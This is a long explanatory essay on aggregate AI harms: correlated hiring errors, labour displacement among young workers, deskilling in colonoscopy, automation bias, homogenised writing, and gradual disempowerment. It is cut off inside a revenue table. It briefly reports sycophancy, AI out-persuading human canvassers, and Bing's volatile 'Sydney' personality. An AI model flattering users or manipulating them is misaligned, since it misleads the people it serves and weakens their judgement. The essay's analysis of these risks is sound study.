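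Developers who expect to compete for many years might slow down even without a rule requiring it, for the same reason that patient pricing agents keep prices high. Each would hold back because it expected its rivals to respond if it didn't. This restraint harms customers when it keeps prices high, but among developers it might protect the public from a badly tested model. A competition authority could still object if developers explicitly agreed to delay their products.

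The table also covers only the developers. If an undertested model causes losses that its developer never has to pay for, those losses are an externality, a cost that falls on people outside an activity and isn't included in its price. They don't appear in any of the four cells. Even a developer with no competitors would then have too little reason to test, so ending the race would not be enough to protect the public.

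### Would a properly aligned system prevent this?

One could object that none of these systems is really aligned. Society doesn't want software that shuts good applicants out of work or overcharges customers, so a system aligned with society would take these effects into account. Aggregate harm would then be a safety problem, and the solution would be better alignment.

Like the accounting firm's model, the systems in these examples are aligned with their users. To be aligned with the public, they would have to give weight to applicants and customers even when the user would rather they didn't. If a shop asked its pricing agent for the highest profit and the agent lowered prices to help customers, the shop would call that a malfunction and probably switch products. Developers who sell to shops have little reason to build such an agent unless a rule makes their competitors do so too.

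A system would also need information about the aggregate effect. A hiring model receives an application but not the other four employers' decisions. If it were told that they all used copies of it, it could predict that they would repeat its mistakes, and it could vary its decisions on borderline applicants from one employer to the next. Bone and colleagues suggest research on this kind of deliberate variation. But it might give an employer a slightly worse shortlist in order to benefit people that employer will never hire.

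How much one system could reduce the harm by itself depends on the mechanism. If one of the five employers switched to an independent model that was no more accurate, the share of good applicants rejected everywhere would fall from 10% to 1%. One shop could stop prices from staying high by always undercutting the other. But if one developer in the table tests for longer while the other releases, the first loses money and the other's undertested model still reaches the public.

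*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes a way to build public values into AI systems. Engineers turn a value such as fairness into a limit on something measurable, such as the gap between two groups' false-negative rates (|FNR₁ − FNR₂| ≤ *ε*). In hiring, a false negative is a good applicant whom the system rejects. All five employers could meet the fairness limit and still shut out one good applicant in ten, because it applies to each system's errors and not to the overlap between them. The design also adds audits of what happens after deployment and gives people in governance bodies the final say. The paper offers only illustrative cases, so it provides no evidence of how well the design would work in practice.

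Defining alignment with society so broadly that every aggregate harm counts as misalignment would make the objection true by definition. But a developer could then no longer establish alignment by testing one model, because someone would have to compare decisions across employers. New York City already requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, yet Kim and colleagues found little research on correlations between models or on firms that share an algorithm. Bone and colleagues want central regulators to measure how closely different firms' biases match, because a single firm would struggle to find this out from its own records.

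## Labour displacement

If thousands of firms bought models like the accounting firm's, there could be fewer jobs for beginners across the profession. But the models also make accountancy cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, and the number of jobs for beginners could rise instead.

### Tasks, prices and jobs

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which of them a machine could do more cheaply. A junior accountant checks invoices, drafts tax returns, phones clients about missing receipts and asks a manager about odd cases. AI might take over the first two tasks and leave the others. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, draw on versions of this model by the economists David Autor, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In the model, automation affects employment in three ways:

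- Displacement: AI does tasks that people used to do, so the same output needs less labour.
- Productivity: output becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, which creates demand for the tasks that people still do.
- Reinstatement: new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

Whether displacement outweighs productivity within an industry depends on the elasticity of demand, *ε*, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose a town's accounting firms charge $300 per tax return and employ 100 juniors, who each prepare 100 returns a year. AI then lets each junior prepare 125, a realistic gain of 25% given that Bengio and colleagues report gains of 15–30% in most workplace experiments. The price falls to $240 if labour is the only cost, wages stay the same and competition forces firms to pass on the savings.

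| | Before AI | With AI, elastic demand (*ε* = 2) | With AI, inelastic demand (*ε* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Returns per junior** | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| **Price** | $300 | $240 | $240 |
| **Returns sold** | 10,000 | 15,625 | 11,180 |
| **Juniors needed** | 100 | 125 | 89 |

In general, if productivity is multiplied by *A*, employment is multiplied by *A*^(*ε* − 1), so a productivity gain raises employment when *ε* is above 1 and lowers it when *ε* is below 1. Demand for tax returns is probably inelastic, because a household needs only one a year however cheap they get. The result also depends on competition, because firms that kept the price at $300 and took the savings as profit would still sell 10,000 returns and would need only 80 juniors.

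AI's effect on wages and employment also depends on which tasks it takes over. Bengio and colleagues report that automating a job's easier tasks tends to raise the skill it requires, so wages rise and employment falls. Automating its expert tasks tends to lower wages and raise employment. Checking invoices is one of the easier tasks in accountancy, so automating it might result in fewer but better-paid accountants.

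Reinstatement is harder to calculate because nobody can list the new tasks in advance, but there are early signs of it. Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, find that about one in ten job vacancies in advanced economies lists at least one new skill, often in computing or AI. These skills raise average wages and employment, but mostly benefit workers at the top and bottom of the skill range. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of freelancers in which demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%, though few translators could have moved straight into that work.

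New jobs may also come later than the losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses US census data to separate employment at firms that existed in 1978 from employment at firms founded later. Jobs at the newer firms built up over many years, as successive groups of start-ups formed.

### What managers say they will do

Rost and Stephany tested the task model on managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. A random half read about standardised tasks such as data maintenance, and the rest read about tasks that require judgement, such as preparing recommendations for individual customers. On a five-point scale, managers were 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when the work required judgement. This suggests that the tasks juniors do put them at risk more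 than their junior status does.

The managers also rated how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years, on a scale where 3 meant no effect. The average was 2.68 for entry-level staff and 2.83 for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase demand for experienced people, but the managers did not, on average, expect it to.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the kind of task affects what managers say, but managers may act differently when they have a real vacancy. Some may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Among firms with falling revenue, 42% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 29% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling.

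### A 19% gap among young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked actual employment using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. They divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then compared employment by age.

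Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap is the study's headline figure, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

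The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay changed little, though the data exclude bonuses and shares.

Records of how people use Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, provide evidence that AI is involved in the fall in young people's employment. Their employment fell most in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where users mostly worked on tasks with Claude's help.

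Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. AI-exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and young people's employment in them has been falling relative to other occupations since mid-2020, well before ChatGPT was released. They attribute 13 percentage points of the relative fall of about 30 to the end of that boom, and 17 to a further decline.

Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9. The adjustment is right if something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is trying to measure.

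The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap, because it has too many large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a government household survey. The smaller gap could be due to chance.

Other government data are closer to the payroll results. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used US administrative records to compare industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of reduced hiring. These records don't depend on one payroll company's clients, but the study compares industries, not occupations, so it can't separate a law firm's trainee lawyers from its receptionists.

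### Remote work and other explanations

Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed. One alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates from March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed their estimate, although the sensitivity measure they used relies on pre-2020 data.

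Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he thinks remote work is a more likely cause than AI. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely. Beginners may be harder to train when they work from home.

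AI and remote work are hard to separate because both suit desk jobs. Rost and Stephany describe a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the link between AI and the fall in junior hiring weakened once the study accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, and the gap between the groups most and least exposed to AI shrank only from 18 points to 15. They suggest the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll data.

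Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined jobs that people cannot easily do from home. Some of these, such as bank teller and receptionist, involve many tasks that AI could do. Young people's employment grew more slowly in these more exposed jobs than in the less exposed ones, a difference that remote work can't easily explain.

Two studies from October 2026, which Rost and Stephany also review, add to the doubts about AI's effect on junior workers. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and employment of people in their twenties after accounting for remote work and the recession, which they consider the main cause. Ando and colleagues, writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied job advertisements in 110 economies. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to others, but not significantly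 more for junior posts than for senior ones. This suggests weaker demand for exposed work in general, although job advertisements don't measure actual hiring.

### Why national figures look calmer

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among new graduates in June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, although one might expect a jump if AI is closing off entry-level jobs. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly US household survey, and also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. They found some link between unemployment and remote work. According to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads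 aren't being hit by AI effect*, they stressed that their results do not rule out larger effects in future.

These results can be consistent with the payroll study because the two studies measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be an accountant and now works in a shop is employed, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. The household survey also includes few people of any given age in each occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect.

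Unemployment has also risen among young Americans without degrees, which EPI's *Class of 2026* treats as a sign that AI is probably not the cause. But young people without degrees also work in jobs exposed to AI, which weakens this argument. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations with few graduates.

Studies of whole economies have found even less. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on research from Denmark and the United States, found no effect on overall employment. Jacobs, in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*, reports that a team from the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. The team also found little sign that AI had displaced more workers than computers or the internet did.

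Such studies can rule out mass unemployment but would easily miss losses in a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups made up less than 6% of the payroll sample, so an 11% fall in their employment reduces the total by only about 0.6%.

A British study that Bengio and colleagues cite compares firms instead. It found that firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring after ChatGPT's release, particularly for junior posts. Comparing firms can't show how many people lost out, since a graduate turned away by one firm may have found a similar job at another.

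### Where safety and security tools stop

AI developers test models before release, set ability thresholds above which they add safeguards, and report incidents when something goes wrong. None of these measures would catch labour displacement. A higher test score could mean more displacement, because a more capable accounting model could replace more junior accountants.

A developer could set a threshold for displacement, such as a model doing a junior accountant's work at a tenth of the cost, but it would also need a way to respond when a model reached that threshold. Developers usually respond to dangerous abilities by making a model refuse certain requests or by guarding it more closely against theft. Guarding the accounting model would save no jobs, and a model that refused to draft tax returns would be useless to the firms that bought it.

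Incident reports would also miss the payroll gap, because it comes from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. If a firm doesn't open a job that it would have opened in 2021, the graduate it would have hired has no employer to complain about and can't know that she missed a job.

The safety framing does apply when managers replace people with a system that can't do the work. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that managers who see plausible AI output may decide they no longer need a skill and stop hiring for it, even though someone still has to check the output. He cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had worked faster. AI tools have improved since then, so that figure may be out of date. Better models would reduce the errors that concern safety engineers, but they could also displace more people.

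The evidence also does not point to an adversary. In a global survey by S&P Global, firms adopted AI mainly to raise productivity rather than to cut jobs. Even so, the share of firms reporting job losses was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting job gains.

Displacement becomes a security matter mainly through its effects on the state, which could include unrest. In a speech on the website of EACCNY, a business group in New York, the speaker warned that uncertainty about future work could cause significant social and political disruption. A government that worries only about unrest has little reason to help people who lose their careers but don't protest.

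National competitiveness also gives governments a reason to adopt AI faster. Rohde argues that when politicians treat AI as a source of national advantage, restraint becomes politically harder, even if the social harms are large. A security framing could therefore increase displacement.

### Slowing AI down or steering it

Bengio and colleagues describe two proposals that would change AI or its use. One would pace deployment so that workers have time to adapt. The other would favour AI that creates new labour-intensive tasks alongside those it automates.

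A developer that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors, as in the race described earlier, and the jobs might disappear anyway. If every developer slowed down, gains in productivity would be delayed too, because the applications that displace workers are often the ones that raise productivity. Extra time helps workers only if they can use it to find other work, and Bengio and colleagues note that studies of retraining have had mixed results.

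To favour AI that creates tasks, developers would have to know which systems will do so. Bengio and colleagues warn that it is often difficult to predict whether a given system will displace workers, complement them or create new opportunities. In the tax example, the same model added 25 jobs or removed 11 depending on customers' demand, which no test of the model could measure. The effect also depends on employers' choices, since one firm might dismiss its junior staff and use the model instead, while another might use it to give them more time to advise clients.

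Tests on realistic work tasks can still suggest which occupations to watch for displacement. Bengio and colleagues also propose collecting data on employment and wages after deployment, which would show the actual effects, but only after they had begun.

Employers could also redesign junior jobs around work that needs judgement, since managers are less willing to give that work to AI. But people usually develop judgement by doing routine work first. A firm could pay to train beginners, but its competitors could then hire them away, so each firm has a reason to leave training to the others. If every firm does this, the profession may run short of experienced people years later.

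### Ordinary economic change or a harm

One could object that displacement is ordinary economic change rather than a harm, since new technology has always destroyed some jobs and created others. Bengio and colleagues write that real wages often grew strongly after past periods of adjustment. In the tax example, customers save $60 on every return. Jacobs reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 6–7% of American workers, but only temporarily. The Noahpinion economics blog post *AI and jobs, again* adds that somebody will always be able to find a struggling group of workers and call it the start of mass job losses.

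One reply is that the gains and losses fall on different people. Past periods of adjustment also caused significant hardship for the workers whom technology displaced. The market does not make the customer who saves $60 compensate the junior worker who loses a salary. Bengio and colleagues add that AI may shift income from workers to the owners of firms that develop or use it. Workers who are easy to replace also lose bargaining power, which has political as well as economic effects.

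Another reply is that the harm depends on the speed of the change. If an occupation shrinks over forty years, most of its members can stay until they retire, while young people choose other careers. A faster decline leaves people with skills they can no longer sell. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, Wang and Wong (2026) built a model of the US economy in which AI triples productivity but reduces employment by 23%, with half of that loss in the first five years. The model also allows for employment growth, and payroll data have not shown losses on that scale.

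Part of this dispute is about the word "harm". A change can benefit society overall and still harm the people who lose their careers to it. Calling their loss a harm is a reason to measure it and decide who should pay for it, but doesn't imply that anyone should have stopped the change. Labour ministries have traditionally handled both tasks.

The larger disagreement is about reinstatement. Earlier machines left people with other tasks that they could do better than the machines could. Some economists expect the same from AI, while others argue that a system able to outperform people at nearly all tasks would greatly reduce wages and employment. Such a system could also take the new tasks. If AI models soon began checking each other's tax returns more cheaply and accurately than people could, accountants would lose a task that AI had created for them.

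## Damage to shared knowledge and human judgement

Epistemic degradation occurs when a society gets worse at establishing what is true. For example, if a model drafts all the tax returns an accountant handles and is nearly always right, she gets little practice at drafting them and has little reason to check them. Her clients are well served, but she may become worse at noticing when a return is wrong.

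AI can weaken human judgement when people lose skills by delegating work to it, or accept its output despite contrary evidence. It can also damage shared knowledge by making what people write and read more alike, and by drawing visitors and contributors away from the human-made sources that people and models both rely on. Researchers know much more about how these changes affect individuals than about how they affect a whole society.

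### Propaganda, false answers and accurate answers

Some damage to knowledge does fit the safety and security framings. Propaganda, for example, has an adversary behind it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The EU's rules for the most advanced models treat harmful manipulation as a separate risk.

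False answers and sycophancy, models' tendency to give answers that match a user's stated preferences instead of the facts, are both safety problems. Developers can measure them and train models to reduce them.

Even when a model answers correctly, people who rely on it can lose skills, and websites can lose readers to it. Better answers may speed up these losses because they give people more reason to rely on the model.

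### Skills that people stop practising

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to a tool or another person. It frees up time and attention, but people may lose the skills the work requires, or never acquire them.

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres used the software on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

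The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the software arrived with those done in about the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. This is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate, though Bengio and colleagues describe it as a drop of 6%.

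The doctors may have become less attentive because they had got used to the software's prompts, but the study can't establish this. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations nearly doubled, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination barely changed.

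A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

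| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poland, 19 experienced doctors** | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| **Norway, 6 experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| **Norway, 7 less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

In the Norwegian trial, the only statistically significant change was that less experienced doctors improved while they had AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have been relying on a tool they still used on other days, and that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. If so, the doctors lost vigilance more than skill. The Norwegian trial was too small to settle this, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of about 5 percentage points.

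Evidence about general thinking skills is weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI rated themselves lower on behaviours associated with critical thinking. This is a correlation, so AI may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. The survey also did not test how well people reasoned.

Learners may be affected differently from experts because they have no established skill to lose. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study included only six doctors. In this kind of training, AI points to something, but the learner still has to decide what it is. A junior accountant who receives a finished tax return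 from AI gets much less practice.

Employers could require staff to work without AI regularly. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too heavily on a system. Such exercises take time, and people often delegate work because it is convenient. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, says in Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

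### Accepting what the machine suggests

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Psychologists first described it in aviation, long before chatbots.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people in the United States checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed each figure to an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures to control the errors. Half the participants had to correct any figure they rejected, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

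Participants who had this extra work accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. Neither did showing people three wrong figures at the start, which one might expect to make them more suspicious.

People with favourable views of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. This finding is correlational, because Beck and colleagues only measured attitudes, using an earlier survey that fewer than half the participants had taken. Every participant saw suggestions labelled as coming from AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without suggestions.

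Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits, but only 31% of those that did not follow the definitions they had been given. People who delegate work may lose the understanding they need to catch the second type of error.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than in products that hospitals use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

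Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary professional work. Nine of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it and four did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. Many of the studies that found a strong effect used online workers, who had little stake in the answer and were paid to finish quickly.

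People also defer to each other. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when it came from a human expert as when it came from AI. But a human expert advises relatively few people, while millions may consult the same model and receive the same wrong answer.

Automation bias does damage only when the output is wrong, but safety engineers can't always reduce that damage by making errors rarer, because people may then stop checking. Suppose an accountant uses a model to prepare tax returns. Checking a return takes her 6 minutes and catches every error, while fixing an error she misses takes 120 minutes. If the model gets one return in ten wrong, a check saves an average of 12 minutes of corrections, so she checks every return and no errors reach her clients. If a better model gets one in a hundred wrong, a check saves only 1.2 minutes,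 so she stops. One client in a hundred now receives a wrong return, although her decision saves time overall. She also stops practising a skill she would need if the tax rules changed and the model's errors became common again.

### Writing that becomes more alike

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines homogenisation as reduced diversity across users' outputs, which may include their claims, examples and phrasing. This can happen without any single piece of writing getting worse. If 100 students each independently pick one of 50 equally good arguments for an essay, the class will come up with about 43 different arguments. If 60 of them instead pick from five that a model always suggests, the total falls to about 30.

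Controlled experiments have found that writing with a model can make people's work more similar. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people who had access to a model's ideas wrote better stories, but the stories were more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays were less diverse when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which a chatbot that helped people write moved both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions towards its suggestions.

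Agreement between commentators is also weaker evidence when they get similar ideas from AI, just as agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence when the judges share errors. Using different models would help only if those models produced different ideas.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, it reported that the models' responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the responses did not form two clusters. They also objected that the original work had compared these responses with responses to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some similarity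 remained under a stricter comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

They also found that different prompts reliably made models' responses more varied, but this may not be enough to match the variety of human writing. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), collections of AI-written texts introduce new content more slowly than collections of human-written ones, even when researchers adjust the prompts to encourage variety.

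Similarity between texts is hard to measure. Researchers often convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate the cosine of the angle between two lists. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that this measure picks up text length first. If AI changed the length of people's essays, a study could mistake that for a change in their ideas.

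Some of the sameness also predates chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well a classifier could identify scientists' native languages from their English papers. The classifier's score fell by 10–12 percentage points over the periods studied, but most of the fall came around 2016, when machine translation improved sharply. The further fall after large language models arrived was not statistically significant. Scientists may be glad that their writing no longer marks them as foreign, and papers can lose variety in style without losing knowledge.

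### Where new knowledge comes from

When a programmer asks a question on a public forum, other people can read the answer for years. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may get a good answer sooner, but nobody else sees it. The loss to people who would have learned from her question is an externality.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared activity on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, with activity on Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the others. The comparison makes a general decline in online forums a less likely explanation, though the study was not a randomised experiment.

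News sites can lose readers in a similar way. The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did. The summaries may not have caused this difference, because the searches that produce them may need fewer clicks anyway. If summaries do reduce visits, publishers lose advertising and subscription income, which pays for the reporting that the summaries draw on. A developer could pay publishers to keep reporting, but its competitors might benefit from the same reporting without paying.

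Models need these sources too. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) recounts 2024 research showing that models trained repeatedly on text written by other models produce steadily less diverse output, an effect called model collapse. Suppose a model learns from 100 texts that each contain a different metaphor, then writes 100 texts by picking among those metaphors at random. On average, only about 63 of the metaphors will appear. If the next model trains only on these new texts, it can't recover the missing metaphors and will lose more of those that remain.

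Later work made this outcome seem less likely. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that models avoided collapse if developers added the AI-written text to the original human text instead of replacing it. In the example, all 100 metaphors would stay in the training data. But old human text can't describe new software or a recent council meeting, so even developers who keep all of it depend on people continuing to publish what they find out.

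### Weighing gains against losses

AI can also add to what people know. Bengio and colleagues report that AI can make complicated topics in medicine and science easier to understand and help people discuss divisive subjects constructively. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomised about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Doctors with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 without it, and had 44% less work reading scans.

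Access to an accurate model doesn't always make people more accurate. Sánchez also reviews a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now old, and the trial did not establish why doctors who had access to it scored lower than it did alone.

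Whether an AI tool's gains outweigh its losses depends partly on how often people use it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raised detection by that much when doctors used it, but their unaided detection rate fell by 6 points, the average rate would rise only if they used AI in more than about 43% of examinations (6.0/14.1). If the true gain were half as large, the threshold would be about 60%. The gain may well be smaller than 8.1 points, because doctors in the trials' unaided groups may already have become less attentive through using AI on other days. In the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the unaided rate before AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

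A similar calculation for a whole society would need much more than national test scores, which also reflect schooling, social media and the pandemic. Researchers could compare schools, professions or regions that adopt AI at different times, and test the same people with AI, without it, and with AI that contains planted errors. They would also have to track what tests of individuals can't measure, such as how many reporters cover a town and how many new questions get a public answer. If people became better informed with AI, were no worse without it, and still had as many independent sources to check AI against, the net effect would be good. No study has measured all of this, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems.

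## Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many small choices to rely on AI could leave people without meaningful influence over the economy, culture or the state, and that they might never get it back. They consider this an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives, and think it could plausibly lead to extinction. Reliance becomes harder to reverse as it spreads. An accountant who has stopped checking a model's tax returns can start again tomorrow, but her profession would find that harder after ten years without training beginners, and so would a country whose firms, newspapers and ministries had all come to rely on AI.

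### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to societies as well as to AI. In their sense, an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They make six claims:

1. The economy, culture and states are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
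3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can speed up losses in the others.
6. If they all drift together, people could lose the power to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

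The implicit influence in the second claim is easy to overlook. A woman who buys a cup of coffee depends on farmers, drivers and baristas, most of whom work for their own benefit, not hers. She can pay for the coffee mainly because somebody needs her work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did her job more cheaply, she would lose both her income and her ability to strike. Employers would have strong reasons to replace her, since software is easy to copy, can run without breaks and isn't covered by minimum wage laws.

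Culture has also depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread from person to person. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed most cultural material, a harmful idea could spread without depending on healthy human communities.

The paper cites "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as a minor early example. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make unrelated models behave similarly.

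States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly's work to argue that this need pushed governments to educate their people and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and human officers sometimes refuse. Automated surveillance and weapons would make such refusals less of a constraint.

People who lose influence in one system might try to use another to protect themselves. For example, workers who lost their wages could ask the government to tax AI companies and share out the money. This would support them, but they would then depend on the government more than it depended on them. Companies could spend their new wealth on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

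Each of these steps can happen while AI systems do what their users ask. Managers want lower costs, ministers want faster services and lonely people want company. No system has to malfunction, deceive anyone or escape, and nobody has to steal a model or plan to seize power.

Gradual disempowerment might look like success if people grow richer while making a shrinking share of the decisions that shape their society, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

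### Whom a government has to satisfy

A shift in who provides tax revenue could change a government's incentives without any change to its constitution. In a hypothetical example, a country raises 100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages. AI then takes over most paid work, and five AI companies of equal size come to provide most of the revenue.

| Source of revenue (billions) | Before | After |
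|---|---|---|
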